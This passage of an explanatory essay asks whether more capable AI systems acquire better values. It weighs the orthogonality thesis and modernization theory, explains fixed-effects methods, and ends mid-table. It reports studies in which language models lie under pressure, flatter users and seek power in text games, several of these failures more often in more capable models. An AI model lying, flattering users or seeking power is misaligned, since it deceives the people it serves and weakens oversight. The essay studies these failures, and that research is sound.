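# Will more capable AI have better values? The evidence from the modernization debate

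## The claim and the argument from human history

Over the past two or three centuries, many societies have grown richer, sent more of their children to school and learned far more about the world, and many of them have also abolished slavery, given women the vote and outlawed torture. Some people who think about artificial intelligence hope that if humans grew kinder as they grew more capable, AI systems may do so too, and giving machines good values may get easier as the machines improve. Others reply that the human record has little bearing on machines, because a builder could in principle combine great intelligence with almost any goal. Social scientists have argued about the human case since the 1950s and have developed ways to tell whether wealth and schooling change people's values or are merely correlated with them. Those methods are also useful for studying AI.

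*Capability* means how well a system performs tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, or approximate it by the size of a model or the amount of computing used to train it. *Values* are what an agent is disposed to pursue and protect when it acts, as distinct from what it knows or says about morality. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty well without being honest. *Alignment* is how well an AI system's conduct fits its developers' and users' intentions and ordinary moral standards. Developers build today's language models in two stages, *pretraining* on very large bodies of text and then *post-training* to shape the model's conduct and skills. A more capable model will almost certainly know more about ethics, just as it will know more about chemistry, but the dispute is over whether it will also act better.

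### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that intelligence *necessarily* brings good values. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Simon Myers and Jim Everett, 2026) traces this idea to Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong, and to Kant, who grounded moral agency in reason. The modern version assumes that moral truths are facts a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover, and that anyone who grasps such a fact is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. The argument needs both assumptions, but many philosophers accept the first and deny the second.

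A weaker version of the claim is that intelligence *tends* to bring good values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended it in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks such a combination normally takes effort to bring about. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, and credits it with wider sympathy, the end of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also points to how few first-rate scientists backed the Nazis. Part of his case is openly emotional, since fear of an alien mind because it is clever reminds him of school bullies. He estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

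According to Peter McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), the economist Scott Sumner similarly thinks that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that the pattern will continue past the human level. McCluskey guesses that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from human trends. Sumner defended his position at greater length in *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a debate on the Doom Debates podcast about why he rates the risk of catastrophe fairly low.

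Elon Musk makes a different argument, though he is often put in the same camp. Rachel Shin (2023) reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* that when Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. In this argument, safety comes from curiosity, a goal the designers would have to give the AI, and not from intelligence alone. Shin also points out that an AI could be interested in people without being kind to them, citing a short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torment them.

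The most modest version of the claim is that more capable models behave better because of how developers currently train them. Myers and Everett accept that there is growing evidence of a link between capability and good behaviour in today's systems. They attribute it largely to deliberate safety work, such as training models on human judgments of their answers and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. On their account, a developer who skipped this work could produce a very capable model that doesn't behave well.

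Different evidence would refute each version of the claim. A single brilliant and malevolent agent would disprove the necessity claim. The tendency claim allows any number of such exceptions and fails only if the pattern across many agents is missing. The claim about present methods could stop being true within a year if developers changed their methods.

### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he allowed that a superintelligence might surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but added that its designers would have to supply its motives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final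 goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and goals as its axes, on which nearly every point is a possible agent.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, from curing malaria to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The definition also lets him sidestep the philosophers who think reason itself forbids some goals. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is enough to make an agent powerful. Similarly, even if there were moral facts that motivated every fully rational being,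 a machine could be powerful without the faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom allowed some modest exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stated in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally easy to build.

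That footnote is easy to forget, but the argument changes without it. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of AI systems with capability *c* that have good values. If the orthogonality thesis is right, logic alone doesn't guarantee that *p*(*c*) reaches 100% at high capability. But the thesis would be equally true if *p* rose from 10% among weak systems to 99% among strong ones, stayed at 1%, or fell. People building or regulating AI need to know how *p* varies with *c*, and they can't learn that from an argument about possible minds.

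*Practical orthogonality* is the stronger claim that in the systems people actually build, intelligence gives little reason to expect good goals. Aaronson rejects this claim and jokingly calls his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that the angle between intelligence and goals may be wide but is less than ninety degrees. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses people worried about AI of moving from the possibility claim to the practical one, and sometimes further, to the view that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. The argument then continues that human-friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have others. This last step treats an AI's goals as if they were chosen at random. The essay's logical objection is sound, but its evidence that people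 are confused is thin. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" as the meaning of the thesis, while in a reworded poll 10 of 13 chose options about possibility.

The same essay lists ways a correlation might still arise. Nearly every developer would prefer a system with human-compatible motives, and producing one might be no harder than producing a system with other motives. Or perhaps a system cannot model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. These are conjectures, and the essay does not estimate how likely they are. Bostrom thought a less welcome correlation was probable, because he expected simple goals such as paperclip-counting to be easier to build into a machine than human-like ones. He formed that view before language models, which learn from human writing rather than starting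 from a short formula for what to want.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values because the two evolved together in living things, both to serve survival and growth. This seems right about animals, but it is less reassuring for humans than it might appear. Values that evolved to serve an organism's own survival, as a tiger's did, favour that organism.

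If the orthogonality thesis is true, the necessity claim is false, and anyone who trusts a powerful AI needs a reason besides its intelligence. The thesis does not by itself show that the AI is dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good values, and lists the other premises an argument for catastrophe needs: that aligning an AI with chosen values is hard, that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be a catastrophic risk to humanity. Leonard Dung is among the philosophers who have defended the thesis against arguments like Aaronson's, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024).

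### What people assume about clever machines

Outside philosophy, many people seem to infer goodness from intelligence without any argument. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies and registered their plans for each one before collecting the data. They report a total of 3,895 participants, although the nine sample sizes they list add up to 3,913. The participants in the five main studies were British adults recruited online.

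In the four pilot studies, participants read only about AI systems, such as expert forecasts of great or modest progress, or a breakthrough that suddenly made one system much smarter. The five main studies compared a machine called "OmegaAI" with a man called Tom. In some versions, participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI extremely high or very low in intelligence. In others, they read that a breakthrough (a pill, in Tom's case) had raised Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be.

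People expected more intelligent agents to be more moral, whether human or machine. They might have meant only that a smarter agent knows more about right and wrong, which may well be true. So the later studies defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition, and measured two things separately. *Moral competence* covered understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments. *Moral motivation* covered wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair. Expectations of both rose with intelligence. In the last study, participants judged directly how a jump in intelligence would change the machine. The expected gain was 1.25 standard deviations above "no change" for competence and 0.92 for motivation, both large by the standards of psychology. The figures for Tom were almost the same. In two of the earlier studies,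 though, the boost in intelligence had improved people's moral expectations of the AI more than their expectations of Tom. One would predict the opposite, because humans depend on each other's cooperation and machines need not.

Participants trusted the AI more when it was more intelligent, but depending on the study, they thought the smarter AI was more dangerous, slightly less dangerous or about as dangerous as the less intelligent one.

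None of this is evidence about machines. Participants read short written descriptions and gave ratings on a scale without interacting with a real system, and some may have assumed that whoever made OmegaAI so clever had also been careful. The studies do show that people readily accept the hopeful claim when all they know about an AI is that it is good at achieving its goals, so the claim's popularity is weak evidence for it. Myers and Everett also worry that if capable models behave well today because of expensive safety work, a public that credits their intelligence instead may see less reason to insist on that work.

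### The argument from history

Aaronson and Sumner have more than an intuition to offer. They have the human record, and the argument they draw from it has three premises:

1. As people and societies became richer and better educated, they became more humane.
2. Their growing capability caused the change.
3. The same cause works in trained AI systems.

If all three hold, more capable AI systems should tend to have better values.

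Most people grant the first premise, but McCluskey gives some reasons to hesitate before accepting it. We can measure economic growth or life expectancy by fairly neutral standards, but we judge moral progress by the standards we hold now. A society that followed moral fads would also look back and see history moving steadily toward its own values. He also describes a trend that many people would not call progress. Over his lifetime, adults have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander, putting safety ahead of happiness, much as a zoo does with its animals. He can imagine an AI treating humanity that way.

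The word "capability" also has more than one meaning. For societies it usually means wealth or years of schooling, while for individuals it may mean intelligence, and these need not have the same effects. McCluskey gives the example of how humans treat cats and chickens. His impression is that greater human intelligence has not made this treatment more ethical, while greater wealth has done so weakly. Most people already know the moral objections to factory farming, and how they respond depends mainly on the price. If wealth is what made people kinder, an AI that gained intelligence without some equivalent of wealth might not become kinder at all, and it is unclear what that equivalent would be.

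McCluskey also splits the hopeful conclusion into two claims, both of which must be true for the argument to be good news. He gives better than 90% odds that the future will belong to agents who cooperate with one another under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. He finds the trend only weakly reassuring about whether those agents will also cooperate with humans.

The causal premise is a question for social science. The last premise concerns *transfer*, or whether a mechanism that works in people or societies would also work in a trained AI system. Aaronson's reasoning is weakest here. He argues that anyone who accepts practical orthogonality must stop believing that education makes people morally better. But one can hold that education improves humans, who start school with sympathy, shame and a wish for approval, and still doubt that knowledge would improve something that starts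 with none of these. An exchange about the LessWrong essay *free agents* addressed the objection that moral progress shows intelligent agents' values are not arbitrary. The person replying said that any two humans share a great deal that an AI need not share with either, and leaned strongly towards thinking that a society made up entirely of high-functioning sociopaths would not drift towards liberalism. A language model is harder to judge than a sociopath because it has absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, including its sympathy and shame. Whether it takes on the values along with the words is an empirical question.

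### Modernization theory

Social scientists know the first two premises as *modernization theory*, a family of theories that say economic development and education bring about democracy and more tolerant values. Its founding text is *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), an article by the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. Lipset sorted the countries of Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America into more and less democratic groups and compared their average wealth, industrialization, education and urbanization. The more democratic group did better on nearly every measure, including income per head, literacy and the number of telephones. Among other reasons, Lipset suggested that schooling widens people's outlook and makes them less open to extremist doctrines, and that a comfortable income lets them take a longer and calmer view of politics. A 2006 commentary in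 the journal that published the article ranked it as the seventh most cited in the journal's history.

Lipset never thought wealth was sufficient for democracy. He gave equal weight to *legitimacy*, a people's belief that its institutions are right for it, and he thought very rapid development could itself lead to extremism. He later argued in *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* that to win legitimacy, new democracies most need to govern effectively, above all in the economy.

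The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied the values of ordinary people rather than forms of government, which makes his work more relevant to the question about AI. In the 1970s he argued that western Europeans who had grown up in postwar prosperity cared less than their parents about order and economic safety, and more about free speech and having a say. He and Christian Welzel later used data from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries similar questions since 1981, to describe a cluster of attitudes they called *self-expression values*: tolerance, trust, personal freedom and participation. In their account, industrialization first makes societies more secular, and then the security and education of a service economy make them more tolerant and more insistent on freedom, which favours democracy. Welzel's later index of "emancipative values" measures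 something closely related.

Richer countries do score higher on self-expression values, by a wide margin. What the critics of modernization theory dispute is the word "makes".

### Four readings of a correlation

Suppose a survey finds that gym members are fitter than other people. The obvious explanation is *cause*, meaning that exercising at the gym makes them fitter. It could also be *reverse cause*, if people who are already fit enjoy exercise and so join. There may be a *common cause*. People with money and free evenings can more easily join, and they also eat and sleep better, so they would be fitter even if the gym did nothing. Or the pattern may come from *selection*. If the survey is done in December, most of the unfit people who joined in January have quit, so the members left to count are mostly fit.

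All four may be partly true, and each has a counterpart in both the modernization debate and AI. Wealth may make nations tolerant, or tolerance may help them grow rich. A well-funded AI developer may spend heavily on both capability and safety, so that its models are capable and well behaved even though neither quality caused the other.

One tool for separating the readings is *fixed effects*, a statistical method that removes every lasting difference between units and uses only the changes or differences within each one. For the gym, the researcher would follow the same people over several years and fit an equation such as

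$$y_{it} = \beta x_{it} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the fitness of person $i$ in year $t$, $x_{it}$ is that person's weekly hours at the gym, $\alpha_i$ stands for everything about the person that stays the same, such as genes or upbringing, $\gamma_t$ for whatever affects everyone in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The quantity of interest is $\beta$, the gain in fitness that goes with an extra hour. Comparing each person only with his or her own average makes $\alpha_i$ drop out, so it no longer matters that gym-goers had different childhoods. In the same way a researcher can compare each country with its own past, or each AI developer's models with one another.

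The method does not control for causes that change over time, such as a new job with shorter hours that leads someone to join a gym and sleep better in the same month. It also cannot by itself rule out reverse causation, and it tends to miss slow effects. If wealth changes values only as one generation replaces another, twenty years of data on each country may show very little even where the effect is real.

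A *natural experiment*, in which some outside event assigns the condition nearly at random, avoids more of this problem. Suppose an employer raffles free gym memberships. Winners and losers are alike on average, so a later difference in fitness must come from the prize. If the winners go to the gym one hour a week more than the losers and end up two points fitter, each extra weekly hour adds about two points, provided the prize affected their fitness only by getting them to the gym. Even then, the estimate applies only to people who would go more because of a free membership. Laws that raise the school-leaving age work in the same way. Children born just after the cut-off date have to stay for an extra year that slightly older children could skip, and the two groups otherwise differ very little.

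Lipset could only compare countries as they were, but an AI developer can run an experiment with more control than random assignment would give. The developer can train two models on the same text, change only the size, and check whether the larger one behaves better.

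## Two correlations: rich countries and capable models

Richer countries tend to be more democratic and more tolerant. More capable AI models do better on some tests of good behaviour and worse on others. It helps to know how strong these patterns are before asking what causes them.

### Rich countries

Lipset's 1959 comparison covered 48 countries and used figures mostly from around 1950. He counted a European or English-speaking country as a stable democracy if it had stayed democratic since the First World War and no totalitarian movement had won a fifth of the vote in the previous 25 years. His test for Latin American countries was looser and required only more or less free elections for most of the period since that war.

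| Average for the group | Europe and English-speaking: stable democracies (13) | Europe and English-speaking: all others (15) | Latin America: more democratic (7) | Latin America: stable dictatorships (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $695 | $308 | $171 | $119 |
| Literate adults and children | 96% | 85% | 74% | 46% |
| People per motor vehicle | 17 | 143 | 99 | 274 |
| Men working in farming | 21% | 41% | 52% | 67% |
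| People in towns over 20,000 | 43% | 24% | 28% | 17% |
| University-level students per 1,000 people | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Within each region, the more democratic group scores better on every measure. The pattern is weaker across regions. The European countries that failed the strict test had nearly twice the average income of the Latin American countries that passed the loose one. Even within Europe the groups overlap, since the poorest stable democracy had an income of $420 per person and the richest country in the other group had $482.

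Lipset warned that these correlations "must not be overly stressed", because a single event can decide whether democracy lasts in a particular country. He compared this to the sociologist Max Weber's dice game, in which each throw loads the dice towards the number that just came up. Germany had industry, cities and excellent schools, but still became a dictatorship. Lipset nevertheless thought it was a mistake to reject a statistical pattern because of one exception, just as a few rich socialists don't prove that income has no effect on how people vote.

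The pattern has lasted, with one large interruption. In *Economic Development and Democracy*, Treisman (2020) calculated the correlation between countries' income per head and their scores on a 21-point scale from pure autocracy to pure democracy. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. From 1850 to 1972, the correlation ranged from 0.39 (in 1968) to 0.74 (in 1919). After 1973 it became erratic and in some years vanished, mainly because several dictatorships grew very rich from oil. Without countries that produce more than $2,000 of oil and gas per person, it stays between 0.40 and 0.68.

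Readers should be suspicious when the Persian Gulf states are left out, since they don't fit the pattern. Treisman defends the exclusion by arguing that these states became rich without the factories, jobs for women or levels of schooling that modernization theorists expected to change politics. That is a fair defence, but it changes the claim, because income is then only a stand-in for something else, which has to be specified. The correlation also depends on which part of democracy is measured. Treisman cites work by Knutsen and colleagues showing that income is more closely correlated with competitive elections than with other parts, such as equality or the quality of public debate.

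The fullest evidence on people's values comes from the World Values Survey. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) uses his index of emancipative values. The index averages answers on four themes: whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience, whether women should have equal access to jobs, education and political office, whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable, and whether ordinary people should have more say. On a scale from 0 to 1, Western countries average about 0.60. Scores rise steeply with a country's level of education, science and access to information, though Welzel notes that Qatar and Jordan are exceptions here too. Countries whose people scored high in 2002 were mostly the more democratic ones in 2012.

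Welzel also reports that sorting countries into broad cultural zones, Western and non-Western, accounts for about 70% of the differences in how democratic they are. He takes this as evidence that culture matters. It also means that a hundred countries aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because much of the correlation may come from one old difference between the West and everywhere else. Welzel accepts that researchers can't identify the mechanism from the data without an experiment. Causation may even run the other way. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by Demand*, find no evidence that self-expression values produce democracy, and suggest that people learn such values by living in a democracy.

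### Capable models

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios designed to pressure them to behave badly. The scenarios cover 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, manipulation, resistance to misuse and acceptance of human oversight. In one, a user with an unsound business plan mentions his experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism. Others give the model conflicting instructions, access to simulated tools or a user who keeps pushing over several turns. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5.

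Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. Petrova and Burden calculated the first principal component of the 37 scores, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 60.2% of the variation, while the next component captured 7.8%. They call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence testing, where people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit, with a slightly negative weight that was too close to zero to read much into.

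They then compared this factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Across the 19 models with scores on both, the correlation was 0.72, which they describe as explaining about 52% of the variance in alignment. To see where the 52% comes from, suppose someone has to guess each model's alignment score. Without other information, the best guess for every model is the average, and the variance is the average squared error of that guess. Knowing each model's capability allows better guesses, taken from the straight line that fits the data best. The share of the squared error that this removes is

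$$r^2 = 0.72^2 \approx 0.52$$

The typical error in the guesses falls by only about 31%, because 48% of the squared error remains and √0.48 is about 0.69. "Explaining" has no causal meaning here, since alignment scores explain the same 52% of the variance in capability.

Nineteen models is also a small sample. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for *r* of roughly 0.39 to 0.88, so the share of variance explained could be from about 16% to 78%. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent, but several come from the same developer. The correlation is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate falls near the top of Treisman's range for countries.

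The AI judge's scores are better supported than its reasons for them. On 50 scenarios that people also rated, the human and AI scores correlated at 0.84, but the people and the AI judge hardly agreed on which specific faults a response contained. Petrova and Burden add that their single factor may exist only because developers train for honesty, safety and the other qualities together.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) used many more models but a narrower test. The test is based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the age, number and social status of the people at risk, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75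 model configurations, counting versions and reasoning modes separately.

For each factor he calculated how much a change, say from an old person to a young one, shifted the model's choices. This gives nine numbers for the model, *m*₁ to *m*₉, and nine for the average human, *h*₁ to *h*₉. The distance between the two is

$$D = \sqrt{(m_1-h_1)^2 + (m_2-h_2)^2 + \dots + (m_9-h_9)^2}$$

Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance fell with model size *S*, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), approximately as

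$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters has an expected distance about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Takemoto's models ranged from 0.27 billion parameters to a trillion, and the curve predicts a reduction of only 56% across that range. The curve also fits loosely, accounting for half the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to the human average than others, especially among small models. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates, since their developers don't publish them.

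### Results in the other direction

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy, two things that many earlier tests had confused. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true, and it lies if it says something it does not believe, intending others to believe it. To establish what each model believed about a fact, the researchers asked about it several times in neutral terms. They separately gave the model a task in which the truth was inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. They recorded a lie if the model contradicted the answer it had consistently given to the neutral questions.

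Ten leading models of early 2025 lied often, from 27% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a Spearman correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Spearman correlations compare the models' rank order rather than their exact scores.

There are two reasons for caution about the negative figure. First, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues counted a model with no consistent belief as not lying. Small models more often lack consistent beliefs, so they can look honest for that reason alone. This must account for some of the decline, though it is hard to say how much. Second, many of the tasks told the model to play a role or serve an employer. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, so some of the extra lies may be obedience, though this makes no difference to the person deceived. The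 researchers concluded that a high honesty score probably comes more from developers' design choices and later training than from capability gained in pretraining.

A second contrary result, on moral opinions, comes from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). Kirgis gave 21 models a survey that other researchers had given to a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read 116 short scenes in which somebody does something arguably wrong, and rate how wrong it is on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenes are based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee on the subway violates care, and a girl who takes the car after curfew against her father's orders violates authority.

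On average the models were harsher than Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the American average than the smaller and older ones. Kirgis rightly calls his results preliminary. The pattern within developers is based on where a few models from each one fall on a chart, and he gives no correlation for it. Newer models also tend to be larger, so his data can't separate size from release date.

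However, the capable models in this study drifted toward putting independence above obedience, which also raises a country's score on Welzel's index. They may have picked up this attitude from the educated people in rich countries who write much of their training text and judge their answers, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

### What the tests measure

These results measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already shown that the correlation between capability and safety depends heavily on the choice of safety test. They combined twelve ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely various safety tests correlated with it. Some correlated with it as closely as one mathematics exam does with another.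 A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its score on such a test rise, and announce progress on safety when the model had only become more capable, a practice they named *safetywashing*.

The models in that study are now very old, so its figures are of historical interest, but they fit well with the later ones. In the table below, a positive number means that more capable models do better or come closer to the human average.

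| What the test scores | Measure of capability | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral knowledge** | | | |
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | Twelve benchmarks | +0.82 | Ren, Basart and colleagues |
| **Agreement with average opinion** | | | |
| Choices in car-crash dilemmas | Number of parameters | +0.73 | Takemoto |
| Severity of moral violations | Size and recency | Negative, no figure | Kirgis |
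| **Conduct** | | | |
| 37 behaviours under pressure | Epoch Capabilities Index | +0.72 | Petrova and Burden |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | Twelve benchmarks | −0.50 | Ren, Basart and colleagues |
| Not lying under pressure | Training compute | −0.60 | Ren, Agarwal and colleagues |
| Not repeating the user's own view back to them | Twelve benchmarks | −0.67 | Ren, Basart and colleagues |

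Moral knowledge rises with capability, as everyone in the dispute would expect.

Agreement with average opinion goes up in one study and down in the other. The studies use different tests, a choice between lives in one and a rating of bad behaviour in the other. Their averages also come from different people, volunteers around the world in the first and a sample of Americans in the second. Agreement isn't necessarily good, either. On average, Moral Machine participants preferred to spare people of higher social status. A model without that preference would be further from the human average, and many people would consider it better.

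The studies do disagree about conduct. The three negative correlations come from models released by early 2025, while Petrova and Burden's sample included many from later that year. In the meantime, developers may have trained the most capable models not to lie and flatter, partly because tests like these had embarrassed them. The studies also used different measures of capability. Training compute mostly reflects the size of the pretraining run, but a benchmark index is also affected by the quality of post-training, and the developers who are best at post-training for mathematics may also be best at it for honesty. If so, Petrova and Burden's correlation partly reflects which company made the model.

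The correlation may also partly reflect competence. A model can fail the business-plan scenario because it is trying to please the user, or because it didn't understand what was wrong with the plan. By the standards of *Safetywashing*, a correlation of 0.72 is grounds for suspicion, since ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another. But a high correlation doesn't prove that a test measures only capability. If greater intelligence made models better behaved, a perfect test of good behaviour would also correlate strongly with capability, and rejecting tests for that reason would discard the evidence. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know why weak models fail, which requires a test like MASK that first establishes what the model knows and then looks at what it does.

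### Judging by present standards

The objection that people judge moral progress by the standards they hold now applies to both correlations. Countries score higher on Welzel's index if their people accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality. As Welzel notes, even the most progressive countries did not accept same-sex marriage thirty or forty years earlier, so past societies were bound to score badly. A scholar in 1900 might instead have built an index of piety, chastity and respect for parents, and by that measure the countries now at the top of Welzel's list might have been in moral decline ever since.

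A further weakness of the historical series is that nobody can check the estimates for the decades before the surveys started. Welzel extends his estimates back to 1935, decades before the first World Values Survey, by assuming that people's values settle early in life. For example, he uses the recent answers of people born in 1920 to estimate their country's values in 1955, when they were 35, with a small correction for the way each generation has grown more liberal with age. His estimates match real surveys very closely (*r* = 0.95) where both exist.

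For models the problem is worse, because developers train them towards the standard that the testers then apply. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their scenarios are in English and mostly reflect Western norms, and their judge was a commercial model trained to follow such norms. If a company could have built language models in 1850, its best-funded model would have been very capable and would also have held the respectable opinions of the time, including some about slavery and the place of women that now seem appalling. Testers in 1850, judging by those same opinions, would have found that more capable models had better values.

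How much this matters depends on the question. Present standards are reasonable for judging whether people can live safely alongside capable AI, since the aim is for AI to treat people in ways they would accept. The worry is more damaging to the argument from history, which depends on growing capability having brought people better values, not just the ones they have now. That argument also implies, uncomfortably, that if AI repeated the human pattern, a very capable system would abandon today's values, as people today have abandoned the values of their great-great-grandparents, many of whom would have hated the result.

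The best reply to the worry is to choose standards that do not shift with opinion. Lipset defined democracy by whether a country's constitution gives people regular opportunities to change who governs them. That test applies as easily to 1850 as to the present, and Treisman's correlations likewise use a single scale for the whole period. Thinking democracy good is still a value judgment, but a fixed test means that nobody can create a trend by changing the definition. Another such standard is the judgment of the people affected at the time. Enslaved people objected to slavery while it existed, so we do not need modern opinions to count abolition as an improvement for them. Much of what people call moral progress, especially the decline of cruelty, still counts as progress by these standards, though they are less useful for judging changes in attitudes to divorce.

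Among the tests of AI models, MASK comes closest to such a standard. It compares what a model says with what the model believes, using only verifiable facts, so the result does not depend on anyone's view of divorce or loyalty. That makes its negative correlation harder to dismiss than a similar result from a test of opinions, even though there are doubts about how it scored small models and developers have since released far more capable ones.

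## Common causes: what remains within one country or one developer

Income and democracy can be strongly correlated across countries even if growing richer has never made any country more democratic. Suppose researchers score democracy in two countries from 0 to 1. Country A scores 1 in both 1960 and 2000, while its income per head rises from $20,000 to $40,000. Country B scores 0 in both years, while its income per head rises from $2,000 to $4,000.

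Researchers who pool these four observations will find a correlation of 0.96 between democracy and the logarithm of income. (Economists use logarithms so that each doubling counts the same, whether it starts from $2,000 or $20,000.) On the best-fitting line, a country's score rises by 0.28 when its income doubles. But both countries' incomes doubled and neither score changed, so if the researchers compare each country only with its own average, the estimated effect of income is zero.

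The whole correlation comes from a lasting difference between A and B, and we can't tell from the data what it is. Perhaps A had a parliament and secure property rights two centuries ago, and these made it both rich and free. In that case the old institutions are a common cause, and B will not become democratic just by growing richer.

### The test on 150 countries

In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues make this comparison with real data. They point out that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but that Lipset's theory is about change within a country. If he was right, Colombia should become more democratic as it becomes richer.

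Their equation is a longer version of the one for gym members. With the letters changed to match, it is

$$d_{it} = \rho\, d_{i,t-1} + \beta\, y_{i,t-1} + \theta' x_{i,t-1} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- $d_{it}$ is the democracy score of country $i$ in year $t$, from 0 to 1.
- $d_{i,t-1}$ is its score five years earlier, and $\rho$ is the share of that score that carries over.
- $y_{i,t-1}$ is the logarithm of its income per head five years earlier, and $\beta$, the quantity of interest, is the effect of income.
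- $x_{i,t-1}$ stands for any other variables the researchers add, such as population, and $\theta$ for their effects.
- $\alpha_i$, $\gamma_t$ and $\varepsilon_{it}$ are, as before, the country's lasting features, whatever affects all countries in a given year, and chance.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the equation for every fifth year from 1960 to 2000, using ratings of political rights from the American organization Freedom House. When they left out the country effects $\alpha_i$, as most earlier researchers had, $\beta$ was 0.072. This means that a country with 10% more income scores about 0.007 higher five years later, which is tiny compared with the gap of 0.5 between the United States and Colombia. But democracy persists, so small gains build up. A permanent rise of one unit in $y$ adds $\beta$ after five years, a further $\rho\beta$ after ten, and so on, for a total of

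$$\beta + \rho\beta + \rho^2\beta + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1-\rho}$$

With their estimate of 0.706 for $\rho$, the total is 0.245, so doubling a country's income would eventually raise its democracy score by 0.17. When they included the country effects, $\beta$ fell to 0.010 and the eventual gain from doubling income fell to about 0.01. With the Polity index, another measure of democracy, including the country effects lowered $\beta$ from 0.053 to slightly below zero. Years of schooling had no detectable effect either.

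An estimate near zero does not prove that there is no effect. The standard error of the 0.010 is 0.035, and the true value could easily be two standard errors away, which gives a range from −0.06 to 0.08. That range just includes the original 0.072. The result is firmer in a simpler version of the equation that leaves out past democracy:

| Method | Estimated effect of income | Range (two standard errors) |
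|---|---|---|
| Comparing countries with one another | 0.233 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
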